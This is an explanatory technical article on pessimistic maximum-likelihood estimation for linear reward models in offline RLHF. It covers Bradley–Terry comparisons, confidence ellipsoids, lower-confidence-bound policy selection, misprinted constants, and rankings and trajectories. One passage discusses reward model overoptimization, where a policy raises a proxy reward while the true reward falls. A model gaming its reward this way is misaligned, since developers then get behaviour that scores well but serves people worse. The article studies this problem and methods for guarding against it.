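# Pessimistic maximum-likelihood estimation for linear reward models in offline reinforcement learning from human feedback

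## The problem: choosing a policy from a fixed set of human comparisons

Pessimistic maximum-likelihood estimation (pessimistic MLE) is a procedure for choosing how a system responds to requests using only a fixed set of human judgements, each recording which of two responses a person preferred. It fits a reward function to the judgements, finds which others are also plausible, and chooses the behaviour with the highest worst-case reward across them all. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, described the procedure for rewards that are linear in known features and proved a bound on how much reward it can lose.

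The procedure belongs to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to adjust large language models after their initial training. In the version behind OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), people ranked several responses to the same prompt, a reward model learned to predict the rankings, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then trained the language model to produce responses that the reward model scored highly. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) divides RLHF into an online kind, in which developers can gather more comparisons during training, and an offline kind, in which they have only the comparisons already collected. Pessimistic MLE is for the offline kind, where developers cannot collect new labels to check a doubtful estimate, such as a very high rating for an unusual response.

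### Prompts, responses and comparisons

In reinforcement learning terms, a prompt is a state s, a response is an action a, and a policy π is a rule that gives a response for each prompt. The labeller judges each response on the current prompt alone, and no response affects which prompt comes next, so the problem is a contextual bandit. It requires one decision per state and no planning ahead.

Each of the n records in the dataset comes about in the same way. A fixed distribution ρ supplies a prompt, existing models supply two responses to it, and a person marks the better one. The record contains the prompt, the pair and the mark. It contains no score, so the reward has to come from a model of how people choose. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

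P(a beats b, given s) = sigmoid(r(s,a) − r(s,b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose response a has a reward 1 higher than response b. The formula gives 1/(1 + e^(−1)) = 1/1.368, or about 0.73, so a person prefers a in 73% of comparisons and b in the other 27%. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 4 gives 98%. The labels are therefore noisy even when the underlying reward is perfectly stable. The curve also flattens at the top. Gaps of 4 and 5 produce win rates of 98% and 99%, which are very hard to tell apart in a small sample. (Zhu and colleagues also treat rankings of more than two responses, using the Plackett–Luce model, which reduces to Bradley–Terry for pairs.)

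### A reward linear in known features

A language model can produce endless different responses, and no dataset compares more than a sliver of them. To say anything about the rest, the analysis needs some link between one response's reward and another's. Zhu and colleagues assume that a known function φ turns each prompt and response into a list of d numbers, the feature vector φ(s,a), and that the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers:

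r(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a).

Only the weights θ are unknown, and θ* denotes their true value. In a language model, φ would typically be the pre-trained network without its last layer, so learning the reward means fitting a new final layer. InstructGPT's reward training also changed the features. Zhu and colleagues hold them fixed to make the analysis tractable, and much of the later theory depends on that simplification. They also assume that no feature vector is longer than L and that θ* is no longer than B, which keeps every reward between −LB and LB.

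Suppose there are two features, where the first might measure accuracy and the second verbosity. Let φ(s,a) = (0.9, 0.2), φ(s,b) = (0.5, 0.6) and θ = (1.25, −1.25). The rewards are 0.875 for a and −0.125 for b. The gap is 1, so the predicted win rate for a is again 73%.

Adding 10 to both weights raises both rewards by 11, because each response's features sum to 1.1, so the gap stays at 1 and the predicted win rate does not change. No number of comparisons between these two responses could distinguish the new weights from the old ones. More generally, Chen and colleagues note that adding to the reward any amount c(s) that depends only on the prompt leaves the probability of every recorded comparison unchanged. Comparisons can therefore show that one answer to a prompt is better than another, but not whether either is good in absolute terms.

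The data do carry information about the scale of the reward, since doubling every reward would raise the 73% win rate to 88%. But we can infer the scale only because the model assumes a fixed amount of noise in people's choices.

Zhu and colleagues fix the level of the rewards by requiring the entries of θ to sum to zero. This convention is harmless when each response has its own weight, because adding a constant to every weight then shifts all rewards equally. With general features, it restricts θ*, because raising all the weights together can also change the differences between rewards. The undetermined level also matters for pessimism, because if the level can fall, the lowest plausible reward of any single response can fall with it. The procedure therefore measures rewards relative to a baseline, the reference vector v.

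With an estimate θ̂ in hand, the obvious policy is the greedy one, which picks for each prompt the response with the highest estimated reward θ̂·φ(s,a). The standard measure of how well any policy π does is its suboptimality,

SubOpt(π) = average over prompts s from ρ of [r*(s, π*(s)) − r*(s, π(s))],

where r* is the true reward and π* the policy that maximises it. If two prompts are equally common, and a policy finds the best response to one but falls 0.6 short on the other, its suboptimality is 0.3. The formula contains only differences between responses to the same prompt, so the unknown level drops out of it. An error in the estimated reward also costs nothing unless it changes which response the policy picks.

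### Why the highest estimate misleads

When many policies are compared using noisy reward estimates, the one with the highest estimate is likely to be one whose reward has been overestimated by chance. Random error is largest in the estimates based on the least data.

The effect is easiest to see in a bandit with one prompt, two options and numerical scores instead of comparisons. Option A has a true mean reward of 0.70 and option B has one of 0.40. Each recorded score is the true mean plus random noise with standard deviation 1, and the dataset holds 200 scores for A and two for B. A's average will be close to 0.70. B's average has a standard deviation of 0.71, so about one time in six it will be at least 0.70 too high, at 1.10 or more. The greedy policy then picks B, whose true mean reward is 0.30 lower than A's.

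More data on A would not help, because nearly all the noise is in B's average. With these sample sizes, B's average exceeds A's in about 34% of datasets, and that figure hardly changes if A has a million samples. Chen and colleagues prove a stronger result for two options with true means of 1 and 0, where the worse option has one sample and the better option has all the rest. The expected loss from choosing the option with the higher average is then at least 0.075, however large the dataset grows.

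The remedy is to compare the options by the lowest reward that the data make plausible, their lower confidence bound (LCB). For a bandit with this kind of noise, Chen and colleagues subtract from each average the penalty

b = √(2 ln(4A/δ) / N),

in which A is the number of options, N the number of samples of the option in question, and δ the risk of error one accepts. With two options and δ = 0.05, the numerator is 2 ln 160 = 10.15. A's penalty is √(10.15/200) = 0.23 and B's is √(10.15/2) = 2.25.

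| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | 200 | 2 |
| True mean reward | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Average in the data | 0.70 | 1.10 |
| Penalty | 0.23 | 2.25 |
| Lower confidence bound | 0.47 | −1.15 |

The pessimistic rule reverses the choice and picks A, which is better, because A has the higher lower bound despite its lower average. It would pick B in about 1 of every 2,000 datasets of these sizes. If B kept its average of 1.10 over 26 samples, its lower bound would exceed A's and the rule would pick B.

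Comparisons can inflate estimates even more than scores do. If a response appears in two comparisons and wins both, it has no finite best-fitting reward under the Bradley–Terry model, because raising its reward always makes two wins more probable. The estimate stays finite only because rewards are assumed to be bounded. Even a response with a 40% chance of winning each comparison wins both 16% of the time.

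A short argument explains why lower bounds work in general. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give it for bandits. Suppose every true reward lies above its lower bound. The loss is the true reward of the best option minus that of the chosen one. Replacing the chosen option's true reward with its lower bound can only make this difference larger. The chosen option has the highest lower bound of all, so replacing that bound with the best option's lower bound makes the difference larger again, or leaves it alone. What remains is the gap between the best option's true reward and its own lower bound:

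loss ≤ (true reward of the best option) − (lower bound of the best option).

In the example this is 0.70 − 0.47 = 0.23, and B's unreliable average does not affect it. A rule based on averages lacks this protection, because its guarantee depends on the largest estimation error across all the options, including poor ones.

The same inequality gives only a weak guarantee when the best option has little data. Suppose that B had been the better option, with a true mean of 1.00. The pessimistic rule would still have chosen A, losing 0.30, and the bound would have guaranteed only that the loss was below 2.15, which is useless when rewards run from 0 to 1. Jiang and Xie point out that the argument also works against any other comparator. So even if the best option has little data, the rule still does about as well as a decent option with plenty. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for a developer who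 can't collect more labels, but it means the rule will usually reject excellent responses that the data barely cover.

### From offline reinforcement learning to comparisons

The idea came to RLHF from offline reinforcement learning, where the data contain observed rewards and the learner may have to plan over many steps. By 2020, practical algorithms already penalised poorly covered actions. In December of that year, Jin, Yang and Wang explained in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* why the penalty helps. They split a learner's suboptimality into optimization error, intrinsic uncertainty and spurious correlation. Intrinsic uncertainty comes from limited data on the best policy, and no method can remove it. Spurious correlation arises when an irrelevant option looks good by luck and misleads the learner, as B did above. A sufficiently large penalty eliminates this third part.

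Online learners often add a bonus to options they have rarely tried, because trying them provides information and soon corrects any mistake. The pessimistic method subtracts the same quantity as a penalty, because an offline learner can't collect more data on those options.

Three months later, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, studied how the method performs on different kinds of data, from recordings of an expert to samples spread evenly over every action. They measured how often the data contain the best policy's choices, which is a much weaker requirement than covering every policy. They found one exception to pessimism's good performance. In a bandit with one state, if the best option makes up more than half the data, choosing the most frequently sampled option gives an error that shrinks exponentially with the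 number of samples, far faster than the guarantee for the LCB rule. With two or more states the exception disappears, and the LCB rule achieves the best possible rate for any mix of data. A set of prompts has many states, so the exception probably matters little for language models.

Banghua Zhu and Jiantao Jiao co-wrote that paper, and in January 2023, with Michael Jordan, they applied the principle to human comparisons. They prove that in a problem with only four actions, the greedy policy can keep losing a fixed amount of reward however many comparisons it has, while the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks towards zero.

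As evidence that the failure occurs in practice, they cite *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). Gao and colleagues replaced human labellers with a fixed "gold" reward model, trained proxy reward models on its labels, and then optimised policies against the proxies. They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. The gold reward rose at first and then fell as optimisation continued. Later work still calls this second phase overoptimization, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as a regime in which raising the proxy reward strictly lowers the true one. The same paper notes that Gao and colleagues found no clean law for how the effect depends on the size of the preference dataset.

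That last detail makes the link to pessimism weaker than the citation suggests. A rise followed by a fall would be expected if optimization drifts towards responses that few comparisons covered. But a reward model too crude to represent the gold reward could produce the same curve with any amount of data, and a penalty for sparse data would do little to prevent it. The linear theory rules out this second explanation by assuming that the true reward has exactly the form θ*·φ(s,a).

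Under that assumption, the bandit method needs one substantial change. Each option in a bandit has its own sample count, but responses that share features do not, because a comparison between two responses also informs estimates for every other pair whose features differ in a similar direction. Zhu and colleagues therefore replace the counts with a matrix that records which feature differences people compared, and replace the interval around each average with a confidence ellipsoid around the fitted θ̂.

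## Fitting the reward and measuring its uncertainty

The first half of pessimistic MLE fits θ̂ to the n comparisons and builds the confidence ellipsoid around it, without using a policy. The ellipsoid measures how wrong the estimate could be in each direction.

### The logistic loss

The inputs are the dataset, the feature function φ, the bounds L and B, an accepted risk of error δ, and a small number λ that makes a later matrix invertible. The procedure uses only the feature difference x_i and the label y_i from record i. The difference x_i is the feature vector of the second response minus that of the first, and the label y_i is 1 if the labeller preferred the second response and 0 otherwise. The reward gap between the two responses is θ·x_i, so under Bradley–Terry the labeller prefers the second response with probability sigmoid(θ·x_i).

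The fit minimises the average negative log-likelihood, also known as the logistic loss:

ℓ(θ) = −(1/n) Σ [ y_i log sigmoid(θ·x_i) + (1 − y_i) log sigmoid(−θ·x_i) ].

The search runs over Θ_B, the set of parameters whose entries sum to zero and whose length is at most B, and the minimiser is the MLE θ̂. If θ gives the second response a reward 1 higher, the record adds −log 0.73 = 0.31 to the sum when the labeller agrees and −log 0.27 = 1.31 when the labeller disagrees. This is ordinary logistic regression with no intercept, with feature differences as its inputs. (Zhu and colleagues print the loss as a sum but differentiate the average. Both have the same minimiser.)

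Two derivatives of the loss matter for everything that follows. The gradient is

∇ℓ(θ) = −(1/n) Σ (y_i − sigmoid(θ·x_i)) x_i,

so each record pulls θ along its own feature difference, by an amount equal to the gap between the label and the predicted probability. The matrix of second derivatives is

∇²ℓ(θ) = (1/n) Σ w(θ·x_i) x_i x_iᵀ, where w(z) = 1/(2 + e^z + e^(−z)).

Here w(z) is the slope of the sigmoid at z. It is always positive, so the loss never curves downwards in any direction and is therefore convex. Θ_B is also convex, so a standard solver will find a global minimum. There may be many minimisers, because if no record compared responses that differ in some direction, moving θ in that direction leaves the loss unchanged. Zhu and colleagues allow any of them.

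When a response has won all its comparisons, the fitted θ̂ lies on the boundary of Θ_B, so the size of the estimate depends more on the analyst's choice of B than on the labels.

### Which directions the data compared

The data covariance is the average

Σ_D = (1/n) Σ x_i x_iᵀ.

If we change the weights by a vector u, the gap in record i changes by u·x_i. The average of the squares of these changes is uᵀΣ_D u. Its square root, written ‖u‖_{Σ_D}, is a length that measures how much u alters the recorded gaps. A change with a large length would have been detectable from the labels.

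Suppose we have 100 comparisons and two features, ignoring the sum-to-zero convention. In 90 pairs the responses differ only by one unit of accuracy, and in the other 10 only by one unit of verbosity. Then Σ_D has 0.9 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. An error of 0.5 in the accuracy weight has length 0.5 × √0.9 = 0.47, while the same error in the verbosity weight has length 0.16. If we know only that the total error has length at most 0.3, the accuracy weight can be off by up to 0.32 and the verbosity weight by up to 0.95. The verbosity bound is three times as large because accuracy differs in nine times as many comparisons. For features that vary separately, the ellipsoid therefore reproduces the 1/√N rule of the bandit penalty.

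Σ_D also records how features vary together, which counts cannot capture. If one response in every pair is one unit more accurate and one unit more verbose than the other, all four entries of Σ_D equal 1. A change that raises one weight by 1 and lowers the other by 1 then has length zero under Σ_D. The data constrain only the sum of the two weights, so they contain no information about which quality people liked.

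### Deriving the ellipsoid

Lemma 3.1 of Zhu and colleagues turns this length into a confidence statement. For any λ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_(Σ_D + λI) ≤ f, where f = C·√( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² ).

Here I is the identity matrix, γ is a lower bound on the slope w, and C is a constant that does not depend on the problem. In the lemma, the compared pairs are fixed and the labels are independent draws from the Bradley–Terry model. Each factor in f comes from an identifiable step of the short proof.

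Write Δ for the error θ̂ − θ*. No feature vector is longer than L, so a difference of two is no longer than 2L, and every gap θ·x_i lies between −2LB and 2LB. The slope w is smallest at the ends of that range, where it equals

γ = 1/(2 + e^(2LB) + e^(−2LB)).

Replacing every slope in the second derivative by γ gives γΣ_D, so the loss curves upwards at least as fast as a quadratic with that matrix. Taylor's theorem then gives

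ℓ(θ̂) − ℓ(θ*) − ∇ℓ(θ*)·Δ ≥ (γ/2) ‖Δ‖²_(Σ_D).

Zhu and colleagues leave out the ½, which affects only the constant C.

Since θ̂ minimises the loss, ℓ(θ̂) ≤ ℓ(θ*), so the left side is at most −∇ℓ(θ*)·Δ. The error is therefore small if the gradient at the true parameter is small. This gradient equals −(1/n) Σ V_i x_i, where V_i = y_i − sigmoid(θ*·x_i) is the label minus the true probability that it is 1. Each V_i is noise with mean zero. For example, if the second response wins with probability 0.73, V_i is 0.27 with probability 0.73 and −0.73 with probability 0.27.

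The proof measures this noise using the inverse of Σ_D + λI. This works because, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the dot product of two vectors is at most the length of one under a matrix times the length of the other under its inverse. Let σ be the average squared feature difference along one of the ellipsoid's axes. The variance of V_i is at most 1/4, so the noise along this axis has variance at most σ/(4n). Measuring with the inverse divides that by σ + λ, which leaves at most 1/(4n). This division offsets the larger gradient noise in directions that people compared often. Summed over the d axes, the expected squared length of the gradient, measured this way, is at most d/(4n).

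A tail inequality of Hsu, Kakade and Zhang extends this from the average to nearly every dataset. Because each V_i falls in an interval of length 1, the inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

G² ≤ (2d + 3 log(1/δ)) / (4n),

where G is the length of the gradient. The terms d and log(1/δ) in f come from here. They are added together, so demanding much more confidence costs little when there are many features. Moving from a 5% risk of error to a 0.1% risk raises log(1/δ) from 3.0 to 6.9, a small change next to a d in the thousands.

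The two sides still use different matrices, Σ_D on the left and Σ_D + λI on the right. The parameters θ̂ and θ* both lie in Θ_B, so they are at most 2B apart, and the missing term (γ/2)λ‖Δ‖² is at most 2γλB². Adding it to both sides, and writing u for the length of Δ under Σ_D + λI, leaves a quadratic inequality:

(γ/2) u² ≤ G u + 2γλB².

The left side grows faster than the right when u is large, so the inequality bounds u. Solving it gives u² ≤ 4G²/γ² + 8λB², and substituting the bound on G² gives the expression for f. Zhu and colleagues do not work out C, but these steps show that C = √8, about 2.8, is large enough.

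The confidence ellipsoid is the set of all θ in Θ_B within distance f of θ̂, so it is cut off where it would leave Θ_B. It is centred on θ̂ and long in the directions in which the data contain few comparisons. The remaining steps multiply their penalty by f, so setting f larger than necessary makes the final policy more cautious.

### The misprint in the curvature constant

The statement of Lemma 3.1 gives a different γ from the one above, 1/(2 + e^(−LB) + e^(LB)), with LB in the exponents where the proof has 2LB. The proof is right because LB bounds a single reward, while the sigmoid acts on the difference between two rewards, which can be twice as large. Theorem 4.2 on rankings and the version of the lemma for nonlinear rewards, both in the same paper, also have the factor of 2.

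The discrepancy is large because 2LB is in an exponent. In Zhu and colleagues' four-action example, L = √2 and B = 2, so LB = 2.83. The printed formula gives 1/γ = 19, and the correct one gives 1/γ = 288. Since f is proportional to 1/γ when λ is negligible, the printed version makes the ellipsoid about 15 times too small in every direction. Because f shrinks only as 1/√n, a developer using the correct formula would need about 231 times as many comparisons to reach the radius that the printed one gives.

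With d = 3 features, n = 10,000 comparisons, δ = 0.05 and C = 1, the printed constant gives f = 0.46 and the corrected one gives f = 7.1. Any two parameters in Θ_B are at most 4LB = 11.3 apart in this metric, whatever the data, so the corrected lemma excludes rather little.

The actual error of θ̂ would usually be far smaller than the bound. A simple way to tighten the bound is to use the recorded differences instead of the worst case. The proof uses only the slopes at recorded gaps, so if no x_i is longer than 1, the gaps cannot exceed B = 2, and 1/γ falls to 2 + e² + e^(−2) = 9.5. A developer can check the lengths of the x_i from the features before looking at any label.

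### Choosing λ

If all the feature differences have zero component in some direction, Σ_D has a zero eigenvalue and no inverse. The lemma still holds, because the gradient is a combination of the x_i and so has no component in that direction either. But the lower bound on a policy's reward requires the inverse. Adding λI makes the matrix invertible, though it also adds the λB² term to f.

Zhu and colleagues suggest a λ that makes the two terms under the square root equal:

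λ = (d + log(1/δ)) / (B²γ²n).

At this value of λ, f is √2 times what it would be without the second term. (In the paper, a misplaced bracket divides only the logarithm by B²γ²n. With that formula, λ would never fall below d, so f would not shrink however much data there was.) The paper also allows choosing λ to minimise the final performance bound.

The misprint in γ also affects the choice of λ. In the example with 10,000 comparisons, the printed constant gives a suggested λ of 0.05, and the corrected one gives 12.5. No eigenvalue of Σ_D can exceed (2L)² = 8, so λ = 12.5 outweighs the data in every direction and makes the ellipsoid close to a sphere. With the corrected constant, λ falls below 0.1 only after about 1.2 million comparisons.

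Even with unlimited data, λ cannot make up for a direction that the data never cover. The loss is flat in that direction, so θ̂ could lie at one end of Θ_B and θ* at the other, 2B apart. In the λ-regularised norm, that error has length 2B√λ, while f tends to C·B√λ as n grows with λ fixed. C must therefore be at least 2 for f to cover the error if the solver may return any of the tied minimisers. Choosing the shortest minimiser reduces the worst error in that direction to B.

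Zhu and colleagues allow λ to be zero if Σ_D is invertible, or if every θ in Θ_B is orthogonal to the null space of Σ_D. The second condition covers the common case where each response has its own weight. Each feature vector then has a single 1, and Σ_D describes a graph with an edge between each pair of compared responses. Adding the same amount to every weight doesn't change the differences between them, so that direction is always in the null space of Σ_D, but the requirement that the weights sum to zero already prevents such a shift.

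The graph must be connected. If people compare response A only with B and response C only with D, even a million times each, the labels contain no information about whether A is better than C, and Σ_D is zero along the direction that raises the rewards of A and B equally while lowering those of C and D equally. A few comparisons of B with C would connect the graph and make λ = 0 valid, though the ellipsoid would be wide along that direction.

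### Weighting each comparison by its own slope

The factor 1/γ in f is partly an artefact of the proof, which combines the smallest possible curvature with the largest possible noise, although the two cannot occur together. A label that is 1 with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is also the slope of the sigmoid at the reward gap that produces p. When p is near 0 or 1, a comparison therefore gives little information about the size of the gap, but its label also has almost no noise.

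Faury, Abeille and colleagues (2020) identified this mismatch in a related problem, the logistic bandit, in *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*. In this problem, a learner repeatedly chooses an option with features x, such as an advertisement, and observes a success, such as a click, with probability sigmoid(θ*·x). Earlier bounds contained a factor κ, which corresponds to 1/γ. With a click rate of one in a thousand, κ is around 1,000.

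The remedy is to give each comparison its own slope as a weight:

H(θ) = Σ w(θ·x_i) x_i x_iᵀ.

This is the Fisher information matrix, which describes the accuracy of the MLE in standard large-sample theory. The weights vary greatly with the reward gap.

| Reward gap | Win rate of the better response | Slope w | Comparisons needed for the information in one even comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 1 |
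| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 14 |
| 5.66 | 99.7% | 0.0035 | 72 |

Lemma 3.1 treats every comparison as if it were in the last row. If we use H instead, the uncertainty in any direction grows at most like 1/√γ, so the factor of 288 falls to 17. If the recorded gaps are all below 1, the factor is 1/√0.197, or about 2.3. This case seems more realistic for language models, since a model's responses to the same prompt are often similar in quality.

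H can't be used directly because the correct weights depend on the unknown θ*. Faury and colleagues get around this with a property of the logistic loss called self-concordance. The slope's rate of change never exceeds the slope itself, so changing a gap by z changes the slope by a factor of at most e^z. If the fitted and true gaps differ by at most 0.5, weights computed from θ̂ are correct to within a factor of 1.65.

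Jun, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Confidence Bounds for the Linear Logistic Model and Applications to Bandits*, prove a bound designed for a fixed dataset. Take any one direction x, chosen without looking at the labels, and rescale the features so that no vector is longer than 1. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|x·(θ̂ − θ*)| ≤ 3.5 ‖x‖_(H(θ*)⁻¹) √log(2(2 + m)/δ),

where m is the number of distinct feature differences in the data. Replacing θ* by θ̂ in H raises 3.5 to 5.2 and leaves a formula that a developer could compute. Neither γ nor the dimension d appears in it.

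However, the theorem has a burn-in condition that is poorly suited to offline RLHF. For every recorded x_i, the squared length of x_i under the inverse of H must be at most 1/(d + log(6(2 + m)/δ)). With d = 3, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 distinct differences, the limit is 1/17. If only one comparison covers a direction, its squared length is 1/w, which is at least 4, so the theorem doesn't apply to any of the dataset. A direction that overlaps with no other needs at least 68 comparisons. A developer could delete the records that violate the condition, since that choice depends on the features and not the labels, but the deleted directions would then have no estimate.

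High dimension causes a similar difficulty. The squared lengths, each multiplied by its slope, always add up to d, and no slope exceeds 1/4, so the condition can hold only if n is at least 4d². For a final layer with 4,096 features, that is about 67 million comparisons.

Jun and colleagues' bound is also limited to one direction at a time. Pessimistic MLE picks its policy after seeing the labels, so it needs lower bounds that hold for all candidate policies at once. For a short list of candidates, one can divide δ among them, which widens the bounds only logarithmically in the list's length. This doesn't work for the set of all policies. Faury and colleagues' approach covers every direction simultaneously. Jun and colleagues restate the resulting bound as proportional to S^(3/2) √(d + log(n/δ)), where S is the bound on the length of θ*, so it again grows with the square root of the dimension.

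For this purpose the most suitable set is probably the one in Lee, Yun and Jun (2024), *Improved Regret Bounds of (Multinomial) Logistic Bandits via Regret-to-Confidence-Set Conversion*. It dispenses with the ellipsoid and keeps every parameter that fits almost as well as the best one. With features again rescaled to length 1 and θ to length at most S, the set contains each θ for which

n·(ℓ(θ) − ℓ(θ̂)) ≤ 10d log(Sn/(4d) + e) + 2(e − 2 + S) log(1/δ).

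The set contains the true parameter θ* with probability at least 1 − δ, with no burn-in condition. Its centre θ̂ is the same length-constrained MLE. Lee and colleagues prove the result by comparing the loss of θ* with that of an online prediction algorithm, whose total excess loss other researchers had already bounded. The algorithm is needed only for the proof. An inexact solver also preserves this guarantee, because replacing θ̂ with a slightly worse fit can only enlarge the set. With an ellipsoid, a bad centre shifts the whole set and can leave θ* outside it.

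In the running example, S becomes 2LB = 5.66 after rescaling, and with d = 3, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 the right side is 292. If the recorded gaps stay below 1 for all parameters in the set, the error in the Σ_D metric is at most 0.54, compared with 7.1 from the corrected lemma. In the worst case, where every slope equals γ, the bound rises to 4.1. The minimum reward over this set has no closed formula, but the set is convex and a numerical solver can find the minimum.

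These results differ in the data they allow. Zhu and colleagues and Jun and colleagues require that the choice of pairs not depend on earlier labels. A developer who collects comparisons in rounds, and generates later responses with a model trained on earlier labels, violates this requirement even though the final dataset is fixed. The sets of Faury and colleagues and of Lee and colleagues allow such choices, and they also cover data collected in one batch. All four results allow pairs to be chosen by their features alone. Zhu and colleagues mention one such scheme, which always compares the pair whose feature difference the existing data cover worst.

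Even with all these refinements, the uncertainty still depends partly on the slope. When people compared only very unequal responses, H is small and the uncertainty is large, because the labels contain little information. Jun and colleagues also prove a lower bound for learners that choose their own comparisons to identify the best option. On some problems, the number of samples must include a term proportional to 1/γ, and this number can grow exponentially with d even when the best option is far better than the others. Freedom to choose comparisons can only help, so the lower bound also applies to datasets designed in advance.

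A later result for bandits is more favorable, but it doesn't carry over to this setting. *Enjoying Non-linearity in Multinomial Logistic Bandits* (Boudart, Gaillard and Rudi, 2026) studies choices with K possible outcomes and proves that a learner's total loss over T rounds grows like √(KT/κ*). Here 1/κ* measures the slope at the best option, so a flatter curve makes the loss smaller. The old constant κ still appears, but only in an added term that grows logarithmically with T.

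This cannot help with a fixed dataset, partly because the method begins with an exploration phase, in which the learner collects new data until self-concordance contributes only a constant factor. A deeper reason is that Boudart and colleagues measure loss in expected outcomes, such as clicks, and where the curve is flat an error in θ hardly changes the click rate. The suboptimality in RLHF is a difference in the underlying reward θ*·φ. An error in that difference causes the same loss anywhere on the curve, so flatness makes the error harder to detect from the labels without reducing the loss.

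### Rankings of several responses

Labellers often rank K responses at once. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all K, then the best of those left, and so on. At each stage, a response is chosen with probability proportional to e raised to its reward. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the ranking, and maximising it over θ gives the full-likelihood estimator.

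InstructGPT's developers used a simpler method, splitting each ranking into its K(K − 1)/2 pairs and fitting the ordinary pairwise loss as though each pair came from a separate judgement. If three responses have equal rewards, any given ranking has probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 under Plackett–Luce, but splitting assigns it 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8 because it ignores the fact that if a ranks above b and b above c, then a must rank above c. The estimate still converges to the right θ, because under Plackett–Luce each pair taken alone follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

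Zhu and colleagues bound the error of both estimators, with Σ_D now averaged over all the pairs in all the rankings. Theorem 4.2 gives the same f as before for splitting, with the correct γ and no dependence on K. Theorem 4.1, which covers the full likelihood, multiplies the statistical term under the square root by K⁴ and uses γ = e^(−4LB). With K = 9 and LB = 2.83, the radius for the full likelihood is about 23,000 times the radius for splitting when λ is negligible.

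The two estimators are identical for K = 2, yet 1/γ is 82,000 in Theorem 4.1 and 288 in Theorem 4.2. This difference must come from the proofs, so it does not show that splitting is better. Zhu and colleagues suspect that their analysis of the full likelihood is loose.

Both proofs also contain a faulty step. They replace the matrix that measures the gradient noise with a multiple of the identity, and then use a bound of order d + log(1/δ), up to factors of K, on the squared length of the noise vector. That vector has an entry for every pair in every ranking. With K = 2 and equal rewards, each entry is ½ or −½, so the squared length is n/4, which exceeds the bound when n is large. The theorems can be recovered with the stated rates by keeping the original matrix and bounding its trace, as the proof of Lemma 3.1 does.

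Theorem 4.3 shows that, for large samples, the full likelihood is a better estimator than splitting. Both estimators' errors, multiplied by √n, approach normal distributions centred on zero. The full likelihood's covariance is the inverse of the Fisher information, the smallest that standard theory allows, and splitting generally has a larger one. Zhu and colleagues checked this with simulations in three dimensions, drawing φ and θ* at random from a normal distribution and using between 10 and 500 samples. The full likelihood had the smaller error for K = 4, and its advantage was greater for K = 9. These simulations support the theory, but they are small and do not test rankings that depart from Plackett–Luce, so they add little about human data.

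The n in the formula for f is the number of rankings, whichever estimator a developer uses. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, and counting them as independent comparisons would make the ellipsoid six times narrower than the theorem justifies.

### Comparisons of whole trajectories

In some tasks people compare two sequences of actions, such as two attempts by a robot to stack blocks. If the probability of preferring one depends on the total reward over H steps, the same method applies, with x_i equal to the difference between the summed features of the two trajectories. (Labels that judge the long-run value of a single action raise a separate difficulty for pessimism.)

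The total rewards of two trajectories can differ by up to 2HLB, so the slope can be as small as

γ = 1/(2 + e^(2HLB) + e^(−2HLB)).

This is the constant in Zhu and colleagues' proof. Their Lemma 5.1 omits the term e^(2HLB) and prints 1/(2 + e^(−2HLB)). That cannot be right, because this expression always lies between 1/3 and 1/2, while the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4. The omission hides the main drawback of comparing trajectories, which is that γ shrinks exponentially with their length. The table uses a modest LB of 0.5.

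| Steps H | Largest gap in total reward | 1/γ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 150 |
| 10 | 10 | 22,000 |

Longer trajectories can also have larger feature differences, which increase Σ_D by a factor of up to H². For ten steps, that factor is at most 100, which shortens the ellipsoid's axes by a factor of at most 10, while 1/γ grows more than 4,000-fold.

The exponential growth depends on step rewards being able to add up in the same direction. If the total reward over a trajectory has a bound that does not depend on H, then γ does not depend on H either. Even without such a bound, a confidence set that weights each comparison by its own slope, such as Lee and colleagues', avoids most of the penalty when most recorded pairs are close in total reward.

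## Computing the lower bound and choosing the policy

The second half of pessimistic MLE uses the ellipsoid to compute a lower bound for each policy, then picks the policy with the highest bound. The bound has a simple formula when the reward is linear, but choosing the reference vector v and searching over policies are harder.

### The lowest reward in the ellipsoid

A policy's expected linear reward depends only on the policy's average features. For a policy π, let

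x_π = (average of φ(s, π(s)) over prompts s from ρ) − v.

Under a parameter θ, the policy's expected reward relative to v is θ·x_π. Zhu and colleagues treat the prompt distribution ρ as known, but in practice a developer would average over a large sample of prompts, which don't need labels.

Let M stand for Σ_D + λI. Any θ in the ellipsoid equals θ̂ + u, where the length of u under M is at most f, so its reward is θ̂·x_π + u·x_π. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, u·x_π cannot fall below −f times the length of x_π under M⁻¹. The policy's lower confidence bound is therefore

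LCB(π) = θ̂·x_π − f·√(x_πᵀ M⁻¹ x_π),

and the parameter that gives this lowest reward is

θ_low = θ̂ − f·M⁻¹x_π / √(x_πᵀ M⁻¹ x_π).

θ_low lies on the surface of the ellipsoid. It differs from θ̂ mostly in the directions that people seldom compared, because the ellipsoid is long there.

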